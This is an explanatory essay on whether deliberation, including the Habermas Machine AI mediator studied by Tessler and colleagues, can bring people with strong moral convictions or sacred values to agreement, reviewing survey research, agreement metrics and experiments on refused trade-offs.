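# Moral Conviction and Sacred Values as Limits on Agreement Through Deliberation

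## What moral conviction and sacred values are, and what counts as agreement

Deliberation is discussion in which people give reasons, hear opposing ones and may revise their views before a decision or a final poll. Some AI researchers want to use it to settle which values AI systems should follow. They base their hopes partly on experiments in which deliberation brought people's views closer together, most of which asked about matters such as the minimum wage or the voting age. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best known of these experiments, in which small British groups discussed public policy through an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine. Disputes over abortion, religion and war are different because many of those involved see a matter of right and wrong, or feel that who they are is at stake. It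 is uncertain whether deliberation brings them closer together too.

An *alignment target* is the set of values, rules or preferences that developers train an AI system to follow. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines it more technically, as a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function (a formula that scores the system's behaviour) and then approximately optimise in training.

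Some proposals for aligning AI with public values rely on deliberation, so it is important to know what deliberation does to moral disagreement. In *A Proposal for Importing Society's Values* (2023), the alignment researcher Jan Leike lists how to answer questions about abortion among the problems chatbots already face. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) attributes to Leike a scheme called "simulated deliberative democracy", in which people contribute their views and AI systems do most of the deliberating. Others want the people themselves to deliberate. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* included pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic, although *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) finds that neither company has fully incorporated the results of such exercises into its models. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) argues that public institutions should set the principles,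 because only democratic authorisation can make them legitimate. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a body of work holding that alignment must accommodate moral disagreement and cannot stop at adding up preferences.

### Moral conviction

A moral conviction is an attitude that a person believes reflects their core beliefs about right and wrong. Under this definition, and in the way researchers measure moral conviction, the person decides what is moral. In the surveys that Skitka, Hanson and colleagues review in *The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (2021), researchers name an issue and ask respondents how much their feelings about it are connected to their "core moral beliefs or convictions". They also ask how much those feelings rest on fundamental questions of right and wrong, and how much on moral principles. Respondents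 answer on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much).

These blunt questions rely on the assumption that people can report their own moral convictions. Skitka and colleagues defend this assumption with research showing that children can tell moral wrongs from breaches of convention by about age three. They also treat conviction as a matter of degree. A yes or no answer to "is this a moral issue for you?" loses information, because the strength of a conviction helps predict how much distance people keep from those who disagree with them, even after accounting for the yes or no.

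The surveys are based on the domain theory of attitudes, according to which people treat preferences, conventions and moral imperatives differently. Preferences are matters of taste, and people readily tolerate tastes they do not share. Conventions are a group's norms or the rules that coordinate its members' behavior. An authority can change them, and they apply only within the group. An American, for example, thinks it wrong to drive on the left at home but acceptable in Britain. People experience a moral imperative as applying everywhere, obliging people to act, and staying in force whatever a court, a government or a majority decides.

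The same position on abortion can fall under any of these headings. A woman may favour legal abortion because she wants it available in case she has an unwanted pregnancy, which is a preference. A churchgoer may oppose it because the church does, which is closer to a convention. Someone else may believe that abortion, or forbidding it, is wrong everywhere and at all times, which is a moral conviction.

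Morgan and Skitka tested part of the theory by asking people about abortion, capital punishment, gun control, immigration, same-sex marriage and other issues. Participants rated their moral conviction on each issue, how objectively true they thought their position was, and how far they thought it applied to everyone. Across 21 issues in three studies, the pooled correlation of conviction with perceived objectivity was 0.50, and with perceived universality 0.44. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one.) Squaring these figures shows that conviction shares about 25% of its variation with perceived objectivity and 19% with perceived universality. These are solid relations for survey research, but they leave most of the variation unexplained, so there must be people who feel strongly that an issue is moral and yet do not regard their own answer as a fact that binds everybody.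 *The Dark Side of Moral Conviction* (Decety, Cohen and Cao, 2025) connects strong convictions with dogmatism and describes them as absolute, objective and universal in the eyes of those who hold them, a description that fits a general tendency but not every individual.

Still, the tendency to treat one's position as plain fact may make deliberation harder. According to Skitka and colleagues, people usually move towards the majority in a group because they fear ridicule or exclusion, and because they are unsure of the right answer and look to others for it. Someone who already takes their position as fact has little reason to look to others for the answer, so they see an opponent's argument as a mistake to correct rather than as information.

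Moral conviction differs from importance and certainty. A homeowner may think interest rates are extremely important, and be quite certain that they ought to fall, without thinking a rise would be immoral. Skitka and colleagues report that measures of attitude strength, such as importance, sometimes relate to other variables in the opposite direction from moral conviction, so a researcher who substitutes one for the other can get the sign of an effect wrong. Moral conviction still correlated with objectivity and universality when Morgan and Skitka controlled for attitude strength.

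### Why no topic is moral by definition

Moral conviction is a property of a person's attitude, not of a topic. Brandt, Wisneski and Skitka (2015), in *Moralization and the 2012 U.S. Presidential Election Campaign*, criticise scholars who count abortion as a moral issue by definition. When researchers ask people how much moral conviction they attach to their views, the answers vary widely on both abortion and taxation. Some people hold views on abortion with little moral conviction, and some regard the level of tax as a question of right and wrong.

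How strongly people moralize an issue also changes over time. Providers in the United States once advertised abortions openly. Skitka and colleagues recount that the early legal restrictions had more to do with medical licensing and doctors' wish to fend off midwives and homeopaths than with morality. Over the past half-century or so, smoking has gone from a habit to something many people condemn.

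A person's moral conviction can change within weeks. Brandt and colleagues surveyed 1,513 American voters in September 2012 and again before the presidential election. Feelings about the candidates both preceded and followed from increases in moral conviction about them, while beliefs about the harm or good a candidate would do only followed. The study covered candidates and a few weeks of campaigning, so it provides little direct evidence about abortion or war. If the same pattern held for those issues, arguments about consequences, which take up much of most deliberation, would do little to weaken a conviction.

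Experiments need to measure participants' moral conviction, because readers cannot infer it from the topic discussed. A group that talks calmly about abortion may contain few people with strong convictions on it, and a group discussing the minimum wage may contain several.

### Sacred values and identity

A *sacred value* is a value that its holder refuses to trade for money or other ordinary goods. Decision researchers also call it a *protected value*. The idea first concerned clashes between religious and economic demands, but as Martel, Buhrmester and colleagues (2021) explain in *Why True Believers Make the Ultimate Sacrifice*, later researchers removed the religious component, so atheists can have sacred values too. Questionnaires ask people how far they agree that their position is non-negotiable, or that they should not give it up no matter what the benefits are. Some studies ask only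 whether the person would accept material benefits in exchange for giving it up.

Experiments on refused trades depend on the difference between taboo and tragic trade-offs. A *taboo trade-off* exchanges a sacred value for an ordinary good, such as a life for money. A *tragic trade-off* is a choice between two sacred values, such as one life against another. For a legislator who regards the protection of the unborn as sacred, voting to legalise abortion in return for a new hospital in the district would be a taboo trade-off. A pregnancy in which doctors can save either the woman or the fetus would present a tragic one.

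Sacred values hinder agreement because much political agreement comes from bargaining, in which each side gives up something it wants less for something it wants more. People won't bargain over what they hold sacred. It is less clear whether sacred values also prevent persuasion, because the survey items cover benefits, not reasons. Someone who would turn down any sum of money might still be persuaded by a good argument.

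An *identity-laden dispute* is one in which a position marks membership of a religious, national or political group. Changing one's mind can then look like desertion, even to someone without strong moral feelings about the issue. According to domain theory, a party supporter who repeats the party line on guns holds that position as a convention and would be expected to change it if the party does, while someone with a strong moral conviction would be expected to keep theirs. Both may refuse to change their minds in a discussion with opponents, but for different reasons, and it would take different things to persuade them.

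Psychologists also study *identity fusion*, a more intense bond in which someone feels at one with a group, a cause or another person, so that defending it feels like defending oneself. Martel and colleagues compare fusion with sacred values, which theoretically come from the moral community, and moral convictions, which are independent of authorities and majorities. Fusion need not have any moral content, and people can fuse with a rock band, for example.

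Martel and colleagues ran six surveys, three on gun rights and three on abortion, using scales for sacred values, moral convictions and fusion to find out how far the three overlap. After exclusions, they had 1,272 participants, 197 from Spain and the rest from American samples. Sacred values and moral convictions were fairly closely related, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.72. Fusion was more loosely related to both, with correlations from 0.26 to 0.66 with sacred values and from 0.28 to 0.62 with moral convictions. Factor analysis, which groups questionnaire items by how people's answers vary together, separated the three scales in five of the surveys. In the Spanish survey, the items on sacred values and moral convictions formed a single group.

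The surveys then asked how willing people were to fight or even die for their position. With all three measures in the same statistical model, fusion was the strongest predictor, though in one survey it narrowly missed the usual threshold of significance. Moral conviction and sacred values each added predictive value in one of the six surveys. These results do not show which of the three is the greatest obstacle to agreement. Answers to a questionnaire about dying for a cause differ greatly from behavior in a discussion, and nobody in these surveys discussed anything with an opponent. The samples were also lopsided. Only 75 of the 760 participants in the abortion surveys were pro-life.

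### Four things called agreement

"They reached agreement" can mean at least four things, and a group may achieve one of them without the others.

| Sense of agreement | What it requires | Example on abortion |
|---|---|---|
| The same conclusion | Everyone favours the same answer | All members of a group want abortion to be legal up to twelve weeks |
| Convergence | People's positions end up closer together than they began | One member gives up a total ban for a ban with exceptions, another gives up "no limit" for a late limit, and they still disagree |
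| Endorsement of a group statement | Members approve a common text | All approve a text that asks for better support for pregnant women and leaves the law aside |
| Acceptance of the procedure | Members abide by how the decision came about | An opponent of abortion accepts a referendum that legalises it |

A final vote shows whether people share a conclusion, but measuring convergence takes polls before and after deliberation, since a group that is unanimous at the end may have been unanimous at the start. Opinions can also converge on an extreme. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, describe a citizens' jury of twelve on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a road through rainforest in northern Australia. At the outset, none of the five options was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven of the twelve wanted to close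 the road altogether, one of the two extreme options.

Endorsement of a text is the easiest of the four to overrate. Tessler and colleagues themselves point out that people may endorse a group statement because they think a fair process produced it, even if they don't agree with all of it. People may also endorse a statement because it is vague. In Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on them online. Klingefjord and colleagues criticize some of the resulting statements, including "The AI should always do the right thing". A person who wants a chatbot to talk women out of abortions and a person who wants it to help them find a clinic could both vote for that statement without coming any closer to agreement.

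Domain theory predicts that people with strong moral convictions will judge a procedure by whether it delivers the answer they consider right, and will think less of it when it doesn't. This gives grounds for doubting that they will accept even a procedure, which may seem the natural fallback in a moral dispute because nobody has to change their mind about the issue to accept it.

People who still disagree on the conclusion can reach *meta-consensus*, which is agreement about which values, options or procedures are legitimate. This is close to accepting a procedure. Dryzek and Niemeyer developed the idea to reconcile political theorists who value consensus with those who distrust it as a way of silencing minorities. They distinguish three ordinary kinds of consensus (on values, on beliefs about what a policy will do, and on the policy itself) and define a less demanding counterpart for each.

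For values, the counterpart is that each side recognises the other's values as legitimate without giving them the same priority. A pro-life campaigner might grant that a woman's control over her body is a real value and still rank it below the life of the fetus. For beliefs, each side accepts the other's beliefs as credible. The campaigner need not believe that a ban would drive women to unsafe abortions, but must concede that a reasonable person could believe it.

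For policy preferences, agreement is about what the choice involves, which can mean agreeing on which options are acceptable or on how to order them along a scale. Suppose that everyone in a group sees abortion law as a question of the number of weeks within which abortion is legal. Each member has a favourite limit and likes other limits less the further they are from it in either direction. Such preferences are called single-peaked. With an odd number of voters, the median voter's favourite limit beats every other limit in a head-to-head majority vote, so the group cannot prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Members may still disagree as much as ever about the right limit. But many people care about the woman's reasons for an abortion and hardly at all about the week, so they have no natural place on this scale.

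Niemeyer and Dryzek's *The Ends of Deliberation* (2007) presents meta-consensus as something authentic deliberation ought to produce. Their 2006 article gives an example from a dispute that involved both morality and identity. In the 1990s, between 60 and 70 people met in Colorado, at first monthly and then weekly, to work out advice for the state government on HIV and AIDS. They included gay activists, people with AIDS, and fundamentalist Christians who had campaigned against gay rights. One activist refused to continue unless the group stopped treating AIDS as a moral issue, while the fundamentalists saw it as entirely a moral issue.

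After long confrontation, both sides realised that neither would convert the other, and they signed an agreement that prevention methods should suit the range of moral perspectives in a community. The plan included moral education in schools, which the gay activists still objected to, and sexually explicit material for gay men, which the fundamentalists still objected to. The fundamentalists also still believed that the state should deny gay people legal protection. On Dryzek and Niemeyer's reading, the two sides could make progress by recognising each other's values as legitimate considerations for policy, without recognising each other's identity.

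This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and Dryzek and Niemeyer retell it partly from the mediator's own account. The participants shared an interest in fewer deaths, although Dryzek and Niemeyer argue that this alone did not get them past the impasse. The participants could also recommend two kinds of prevention at once and let each community use the one that suited it. An abortion law, by contrast, has to permit or forbid a given act, and legislators who fully recognised one another's values would still have to decide which.

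## An AI mediator on British policy questions: the Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is a pair of language models that Google DeepMind trained to write group statements for small groups whose members disagree. Its makers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people reasoning together under ideal conditions will come to agree. Tessler and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 with 5,734 adults living in the United Kingdom. On average, groups that used the machine ended less divided than they began. How far this result applies to disputes over right and wrong depends on what kind of change the researchers measured and which questions people discussed.

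### How the mediator works

In the standard procedure, about five people spend an hour on three questions, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never speak to one another. For each question, each person has five minutes to privately write an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.

One of the two models, a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla, drafts 16 candidate group statements from all the members' opinions. A smaller model then predicts, from each member's opinion, how that member would rank the candidates. The system counts these predicted rankings as ballots using the Schulze method, which compares candidates two at a time. A candidate that beats every other one head to head wins, and near-identical drafts cannot split the vote.

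The system runs the simulated election several times and shows the members the winning statements. They rate how strongly they endorse each statement and how well argued it is, then rank the statements in a real election under the same rule. Each member writes a private critique of the winner, and the models use the critiques to produce revised statements. The members rate and rank these, then choose between the first winner and the revised winner. In the three main cohorts, they preferred the revised winner between 64% and 68% of the time.

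Each participant deals with the model privately, much as a party meets alone with a mediator in a caucus. This frees people from worrying about how the others will judge them, but they see opposing reasons only as the model presents them, which makes this a thin kind of deliberation.

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version of the system and includes some of its output. In one example, four people considered whether to ban smoking in the home. Three opposed a ban and one wanted to ban smoking everywhere. The model's statement rejected a ban in the home, as the majority did, on the ground that the home is private. It supported a ban in public places, which was part of what the dissenter wanted. Two of the opponents strongly agreed with the statement, the third somewhat agreed,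 and the dissenter somewhat disagreed.

Tessler and colleagues also compared the machine with human mediators. In each of 75 groups of six, one member acted as mediator, received some training and was offered a bonus for statements the group liked best. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Outside raters found its statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no better at including the minority's. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the experiment does not show how the machine compares with a professional mediator.

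### What the agreement index measures

People may prefer a statement simply because it is well written. To find out whether groups became less divided, Tessler and colleagues therefore asked participants to rate a plain claim, such as "Taxes are too high", before the first discussion and again after the last. Participants used a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".

From these ratings they calculated *group agreement*, the percentage of the group on one side minus the percentage on the other, ignoring the sign. If *a* members agree to any degree, *d* disagree to any degree, and the group has *n* members, then:

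group agreement = 100 × |*a* − *d*| / *n*

An evenly split group scores 0 and a unanimous one 100. Neutral members count towards *n* but belong to neither side, so a group with four in favour, none against and one neutral scores 80. (Bakker and colleagues left neutral members out altogether in 2022, which would put the same group at the maximum.)

Suppose a group of five starts with three in favour and two against, which gives a score of 60 − 40 = 20. If one opponent changes sides, the score triples to 80 − 20 = 60, even though that person may only have moved from "somewhat disagree" to "somewhat agree" and the other four did not change their views.

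The index also ignores any movement that stops short of the midpoint. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, a group whose ratings go from 7, 7, 7, 1, 1 to 5, 5, 5, 3, 3 has come much closer together, yet it scores 20 both times. A group that goes from 5, 5, 5, 5, 3 to 7, 7, 7, 7, 5 rises from 60 to 100, although the fifth member is still two points from the others. The index measures how lopsided a group is, which often, but not always, goes along with convergence.

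This is a serious drawback for moral disputes. Someone who goes from strongly opposing abortion to somewhat opposing it has moved a long way, but the index does not count that change. A rise in the index may also come entirely from people who started near the middle.

### How far people moved

The main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups, who held 1,047 discussions. Group agreement rose by 8.6 points in the first cohort, 9.3 in the second and 5.9 in the third. According to the Taipei Times (2024), the average rise of about eight points is equivalent to four in every 100 people switching sides on an evenly split topic. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions.

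The proportion of groups with everyone on the same side also rose, from 22.8% to 38.6% in the first cohort, with similar shifts in the other two. More than 60% of groups in the first cohort still had at least one member who was neutral or on the other side.

After each discussion, participants said whether their view had changed. They reported no change in 60.3% of cases and movement towards the group's opinion in 30.1%. In 66.6% of cases, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. These 60.3% and 66.6% figures add up to more than 100%, so in at least a quarter of cases people must have preferred the group's statement while reporting that their view hadn't changed. Some may have changed their minds without noticing, while others may have found that the statement expressed their existing view better than they had.

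Reading other people's opinions had no such effect. Tessler and colleagues had another 372 people, in 75 groups, rate one another's opinions instead of group statements. Their agreement fell by half a point, which is indistinguishable from no change. The difference between these groups and those that used the machine was statistically significant. This is good evidence that the mediation had an effect beyond that of exposure to other people's opinions. But the readers also skipped the critique phase, so they had less occasion to reconsider their views. Nobody in either condition talked to anyone, so we can learn little from the comparison about how the machine would perform against a conversation.

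The effect may not require AI. In an exploratory analysis of the experiment with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence in the rounds where the human's statement beat the machine's. Participants may converge because a third party proposes a common text, whether that party is a human or an AI.

When people moved, they moved more often towards the majority. Among discussions that began with some disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32% and the minority in 20% to 26%. But the statements shifted towards the minority when they were revised. Tessler and colleagues estimated how much each side's opinions contributed by converting each text into a string of numbers and placing it on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions received a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

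### Which questions people discussed

DeepMind's researchers wrote 175 seed questions and used Chinchilla to generate 10,000 more. They reviewed these for safety, ethics, clarity and potential to stimulate diverse discussion, partly to reduce the risk of offensive comments. About 5,500 questions remained. In the main article, Tessler and colleagues do not separate the questions they dropped as risky from those they dropped as unclear or repetitive.

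Bakker and colleagues were more explicit about the screening in 2022, when they cut 3,500 questions to 2,922. They give seven reasons for excluding a question. Some concern quality, such as jargon, false presuppositions or plain nonsense. Three others bear directly on moral disputes:

- The question might provoke extremist views or discriminatory attitudes, particularly if the discussion could affect protected groups differently. The protected characteristics include religion or belief, sex, pregnancy and sexual orientation.
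- The question proposes violence against a person or group.
- The question concerns a decision for another country to make.

A reviewer who applied these rules strictly could have rejected most questions about abortion, many about religion, and any about whether a foreign government should end a war. The reviewer might have accepted a question about whether Britain should send weapons abroad. The 2024 team may have used different rules. The main article mentions no question on abortion, religion or war, and its examples include privatising the National Health Service and raising taxes. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), which reuses opinions from a 2023 British experiment of the same design, lists the minimum wage, universal basic income and climate change among the topics.

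Some moral questions remained after the screening. The questions that passed the researchers' review included compulsory vaccination and whether to replace prisons with rehabilitation, and many people hold views on both with moral conviction. One of the seed questions in 2022 was whether to adopt blasphemy laws, although the researchers used the seeds only to generate other questions.

Some questions also didn't divide the people who discussed them. In the 2022 tests, about half of the discussions on familiar topics had no dissent. In the main experiments of 2024, 77% of discussions began with some disagreement, though it may have been as little as one person against four.

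Participants rated how important each question was before and after the discussions, but the main article describes no question about moral conviction, and importance is a poor substitute for it. Without a measure of conviction, a rise in agreement could come from people with strong convictions who changed their minds or from people who had no strong convictions in the first place. The evidence about conviction makes the second seem more likely, but the experiments can't confirm this.

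Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, objects that an AI system in effect set the political agenda, because it generated the questions and its designers then removed the ones they thought dangerous. Researchers have good reason to protect paid volunteers from abuse, but a method tested on questions chosen because they were unlikely to inflame people has not yet been shown to work on inflammatory ones.

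### Asylum and Brexit

The most informative results on particular topics come from a virtual citizens' assembly that Tessler and colleagues held in April and May 2023. The Sortition Foundation, which organises citizens' assemblies, recruited 200 people to match the British population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They met online for an hour a week over three weeks and used the same procedure as the earlier groups, without hearing from experts. The researchers chose nine questions on topics that earlier participants had rated as highly important. Every group discussed all nine, so the researchers could check whether separate groups moved in the same direction.

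| Topic | Change from before to after | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing the number of people in prison | Support rose from 60% to 75% | p < 0.001 |
| Making it easier for asylum seekers to enter | Support rose from 39% to 51% | p < 0.001 |
| Encouraging national pride | Support rose from 42% to 57% | p < 0.05 |
| Raising the minimum wage | Support rose from 77% to 85% | p < 0.05 |
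| Reaching net zero emissions | Support rose from 75% to 80% | p < 0.05 |
| Free childcare from birth | Opposition rose from 33% to 41% | Not significant |
| Brexit | No change | None |
| Retirement age | No consistent shift | None |
| Value of the internet | No consistent shift | None |

These analyses were exploratory, and with nine questions a few low p-values can occur by chance. A standard correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by nine, lowering it to about 0.006. The shifts on prisons and asylum clearly meet this stricter threshold. For the other three, Tessler and colleagues report only that the p-values were below 0.05.

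The asylum result is the study's strongest evidence that convergence might extend to moral disputes. Many people see the treatment of refugees as a matter of right and wrong, and many also connect it to what kind of country Britain is, yet support rose by 12 points. The result on national pride, a topic close to identity, is weaker evidence in the same direction. Together, the two results count against the idea that people never change their views on such topics.

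But movement in a common direction can leave a population more evenly divided than before. If 5% of the assembly was neutral on asylum both times, roughly the proportion of neutral ratings Bakker and colleagues found in 2022, the split would have gone from 39% versus 56% to 51% versus 44%, and the agreement index for the whole assembly would have fallen from 17 to 7. On prisons, the same assumption gives a rise in the index from 25 to 55. Average agreement within the small groups did increase across the nine questions, but the published percentages for asylum are clearer evidence of persuasion than of convergence.

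Participants judged whether the country should make entry *easier*, and someone can accept a slightly easier system without giving up any principle about borders. Asking whether a state may ever turn refugees away would have tested principles more directly.

Brexit is the case that fits the pessimistic view. Tessler and colleagues expected opinions on Brexit to be more entrenched, and they found no change. By 2023, Leave and Remain had been rival political identities for years, and most people had heard the arguments many times. A statement drafted from five short paragraphs was unlikely to give them a new reason.

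However, opinions on the retirement age and the internet also showed no consistent shift, and few people build an identity around the internet. Opinions may not move for many reasons, including that people already knew the arguments, how the question was worded and where opinion stood at the start. Because the assembly had only one question on each topic, the effects of these factors cannot be separated from that of identity. The Brexit result is therefore weak evidence that identity blocks convergence. The asylum result is fairly good evidence that a morally charged topic does not always block it. Neither result shows what happened to the people with the strongest convictions.

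Participants gave their second ratings straight after the discussions, so their shifts in opinion may not have lasted. The machine might also have nudged people. Tessler and colleagues found no statistically significant tendency for groups to move towards "agree" more often when its statements leaned that way (p = 0.15), which makes a large bias less likely but does not rule out a small one.

### Common ground as settled disagreement

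Palomo Hernández argues that the Habermas Machine's design puts too much weight on agreement and confines people to producing and rating opinions in private. Tessler and colleagues had already addressed part of this criticism by pointing out that a group statement need not express a single view. It can describe a range of opinions, and people may endorse it as a form of "settled disagreement".

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) develop the reply in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They take "common ground" from linguistics, where it means propositions people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing them. A mediator could write a statement of shared values, or set out where a group agrees and disagrees, which would give the next discussion an agenda. They add that people might accept an outcome as legitimate because the process was fair.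 They call this meta-consensus, but it is closer to accepting the procedure than to recognising an opponent's values as legitimate.

This is a reasonable aim for a dispute such as abortion. A group might agree that it wants fewer unwanted pregnancies and record that its members disagree about whether a fetus has a right to life. Committed people on both sides could endorse the whole statement. It would help them focus their argument on what they actually disagree about, and might show each side that the other is not acting from malice.

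However, high endorsement of such a statement is not evidence of convergence, and a legislator deciding whether a clinic may perform an abortion at fourteen weeks would get no answer from it. The reply defends the machine as a way to clarify disputes, a more modest achievement than the convergence reported in 2024.

Theickly system's training may also keep it from mapping disagreement accurately. DeepMind trained it to produce statements that people endorse, and Tessler and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that optimising for endorsement in large groups could lead to short, bland statements. The researchers found the statements informative in groups of five, but they had mostly given those groups policy questions with room for detail and compromise.

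The system treats each written opinion as sincere. Participants in 2023 had little reason to lie, because no law depended on what they wrote. An activist who knew that a group statement would shape abortion law might exaggerate, or reject every draft that conceded anything. Rankings offer some protection, because no one can gain influence by claiming an especially intense preference, but people can misreport rankings too. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues leave open whether participants would deliberate in good faith when the political stakes were real.

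### Related experiments and successors

Gun control in the United States is a harder subject than most of the British questions, because many Americans attach both moral conviction and political identity to it. In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse*, Argyle and colleagues (2023) used a language model to suggest more considerate rewordings to people arguing about gun control online, and the suggestions improved the conversations. Their model helped people express their own messages, whereas the Habermas Machine writes a text for the whole group. Better conversation also differs from convergence, because two people can come to feel understood by each other while remaining just as sure of their views on guns.

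In a later project, *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) built a tool for practising the search for consensus. An AI interviewer first recorded conversations with 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should prefer domestic job applicants to foreign ones. Users then draft a policy, and a language model predicts how far each interviewee would support it. On average, the model's predictions matched votes the interviewees had already cast 82% of the time.

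In the experiment, 44 university students tried to write policies with as much predicted support as possible. Students in the control condition saw how support was distributed but could not hear the interviewees' reasons. Those who could hear the reasons reported better perspective-taking, and their statements acknowledged other viewpoints more. Ravi and colleagues measured these skills and the quality of the statements, but did not test whether people who disagreed moved towards one another. The interviewees never heard the policies or had a chance to change their minds.

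The Habermas Machine requires people to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) presents a system in which AI representatives deliberate on their behalf. This could allow many more people to take part, but it makes agreement harder to interpret. If two representatives agree on a text about abortion, the people they represent have not heard each other's reasons and may hold the same views as before. To find out whether anyone's views had changed, researchers would have to ask the people themselves before and after showing them the agreed text.

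## Experiments on trades that people refuse to make

To find terms that two sides can accept, a mediator usually has to learn what each would give up, and in return for what. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how people respond when such a trade involves something they hold sacred. Their experiments, which used questionnaires and imagined decisions, show which trades people refuse, how firm the refusals are, and how people judge someone who considers such a trade. Participants never discussed anything with an opponent, so the experiments do not measure whether discussion brings opponents closer to agreement.

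### Rules about actions

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, proposed that people refuse trades because they follow rules about what one may do, whatever the consequences. If this is right, a person who refuses to trade a value should also tend to:

- treat a small violation as no better than a large one (insensitivity to quantity)
- care especially about their own part in the violation (agent relativity)
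- feel morally obliged to uphold the value
- become angry at the thought of trading it
- deny, through wishful thinking, that anyone needs to trade it

Baron and Spranca ran five studies in which people answered questions about several values or said how much they would pay to prevent a harmful action. All five tendencies correlated with refusing to trade. The correlations held even when participants could not reveal to the experimenters which values their answers concerned, which suggests that they were not refusing only to look principled.

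*What's bad is easy*, a study of taboo values and emotion, illustrates *insensitivity to quantity* with the example of someone for whom one abortion is as bad as 100. To test for agent relativity, Baron and Spranca asked about buying the last share on special offer in a company that does something the respondent opposes. Another buyer would take the share if the respondent didn't, so declining it would change nothing. People with protected values still tended to think it wrong to buy.

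Lim and Baron put similar questions to 230 students in Malaysia, Singapore and the United States in 1996. The students considered 20 actions, such as logging untouched forests and exporting toxic waste to poorer countries. For each, they could say that they did not oppose it, that nobody should allow it unless the benefits were great enough, or that nobody should allow it under any circumstances. The last answer counted as a protected value and made up 54.5% of responses. Lim and Baron had picked actions likely to provoke that answer, so the figure does not measure how common protected values are in general.

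One of the actions was aborting a normal fetus early in pregnancy. In Singapore, 74% of students opposed this, but only 17% opposed it under all circumstances. In the United States, 53% opposed it, and 27% opposed it under all circumstances. American opponents were therefore about twice as likely as Singaporean opponents to rule out any exception, so the dispute could be harder to settle in the United States even though a smaller share opposed the action there.

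Lim and Baron also asked students whether an action is worse if twice as many people do it. On average across the 20 actions, 36% of those with a protected value said yes, against 50% of those with an ordinary objection. This difference is in the predicted direction, but the low figure for ordinary objectors suggests that the question confused some of them. Later work casts more doubt on the claim that protected values make people insensitive to quantity. Bartels and Medin (2007), in *Are Morally Motivated Decision Makers Insensitive to the Consequences of Their Choices?*, measured preferences in two ways. They reproduced the earlier result with one measure, but with the other, people with protected values were *more* sensitive to quantity than other people.

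The answers about motives are more worrying for deliberation. Of the students with a protected value, 85% agreed that people who say anyone needs to do the action are really just looking out for themselves, compared with 60% of those with ordinary objections. Someone who thinks this of an opponent will probably discount the opponent's reasons before hearing them.

### Prices and priorities

Economists usually assume that enough of one good can make up for the loss of another. Let *m* be the amount of an ordinary good, such as money, and *s* the amount of a sacred one, such as the number of ancient forests left standing. In the additive model, a person's satisfaction with an outcome is

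U = a·m + b·s

where *a* and *b* are positive weights. If *s* falls by 3, satisfaction falls by 3b, and the person needs 3b/a more of *m* to be as satisfied as before. With a = 1 and b = 20, the price of losing three forests is 60. A larger *b* raises the price, but there is always a price.

*How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (Baron and Leshner, 2000) defines a protected value as one with an infinite price. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues doubt that infinite utility is a coherent idea. One problem is that if *b* is infinite, keeping one forest and keeping ten are both worth infinity, so the formula cannot rank them.

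The lexical model avoids this problem by dropping the sum. It ranks outcomes the way a dictionary ranks words, by the first letter and then, only if that is the same, by the next. A person with lexical preferences compares *s* first and looks at *m* only to break a tie:

(s, m) is better than (s′, m′) if s > s′, or if s = s′ and m > m′

In the lexical model, a person who treats forests as a protected good prefers ten forests and no money to nine forests and any amount of money. Economists often draw preferences as indifference curves, which join combinations of goods that a person likes equally well. Poliquin notes in *Protected Values, Range Effects, Guilt, and Tradeoff Difficulty in Moral Decision Making* that nobody can draw such a curve for a protected good. This is because two different combinations are never equally good in the lexical model.

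The lexical model doesn't quite match what Baron and Spranca describe, because a person who puts *s* first still prefers losing one forest to losing two. Someone who follows a rule against destroying forests may regard both losses as equally forbidden. For that person, *s* has only two values, depending on whether anyone has broken the rule. Many legal disputes have this form, since a clause is either in the law or not.

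The following example, with invented numbers, shows how this affects bargaining. Two legislators, Clare and Paul, are negotiating over a law that forbids abortion after twelve weeks. Clare wants to raise the limit to eighteen weeks, and Paul wants to keep it at twelve. Each also has public money for projects in their own district and can transfer it to the other.

*Both have a price.* Clare would give up to £6 million for the higher limit, and Paul would put up with it for anything over £4 million. If Clare transfers £5 million to Paul, each is £1 million better off by their own reckoning.

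*Both care about the limit before the transfer, but they disagree about what the limit should be.* Clare now ranks any law with the higher limit above any law without it, and Paul does the reverse. The law can have only one limit, so one of them will reject it whether the transfer is £5 million or £500 million.

*They put different clauses first.* Suppose current law also lets hospitals require doctors to take part in abortions. Clare still puts the higher limit first, and she would dislike letting doctors refuse only as much as losing £3 million. Paul puts the doctors' right to refuse first, and he would again accept the higher limit for £4 million. A law that raises the limit and lets doctors refuse gives each of them what they rank first, so both prefer it to the current law even if no money changes hands.

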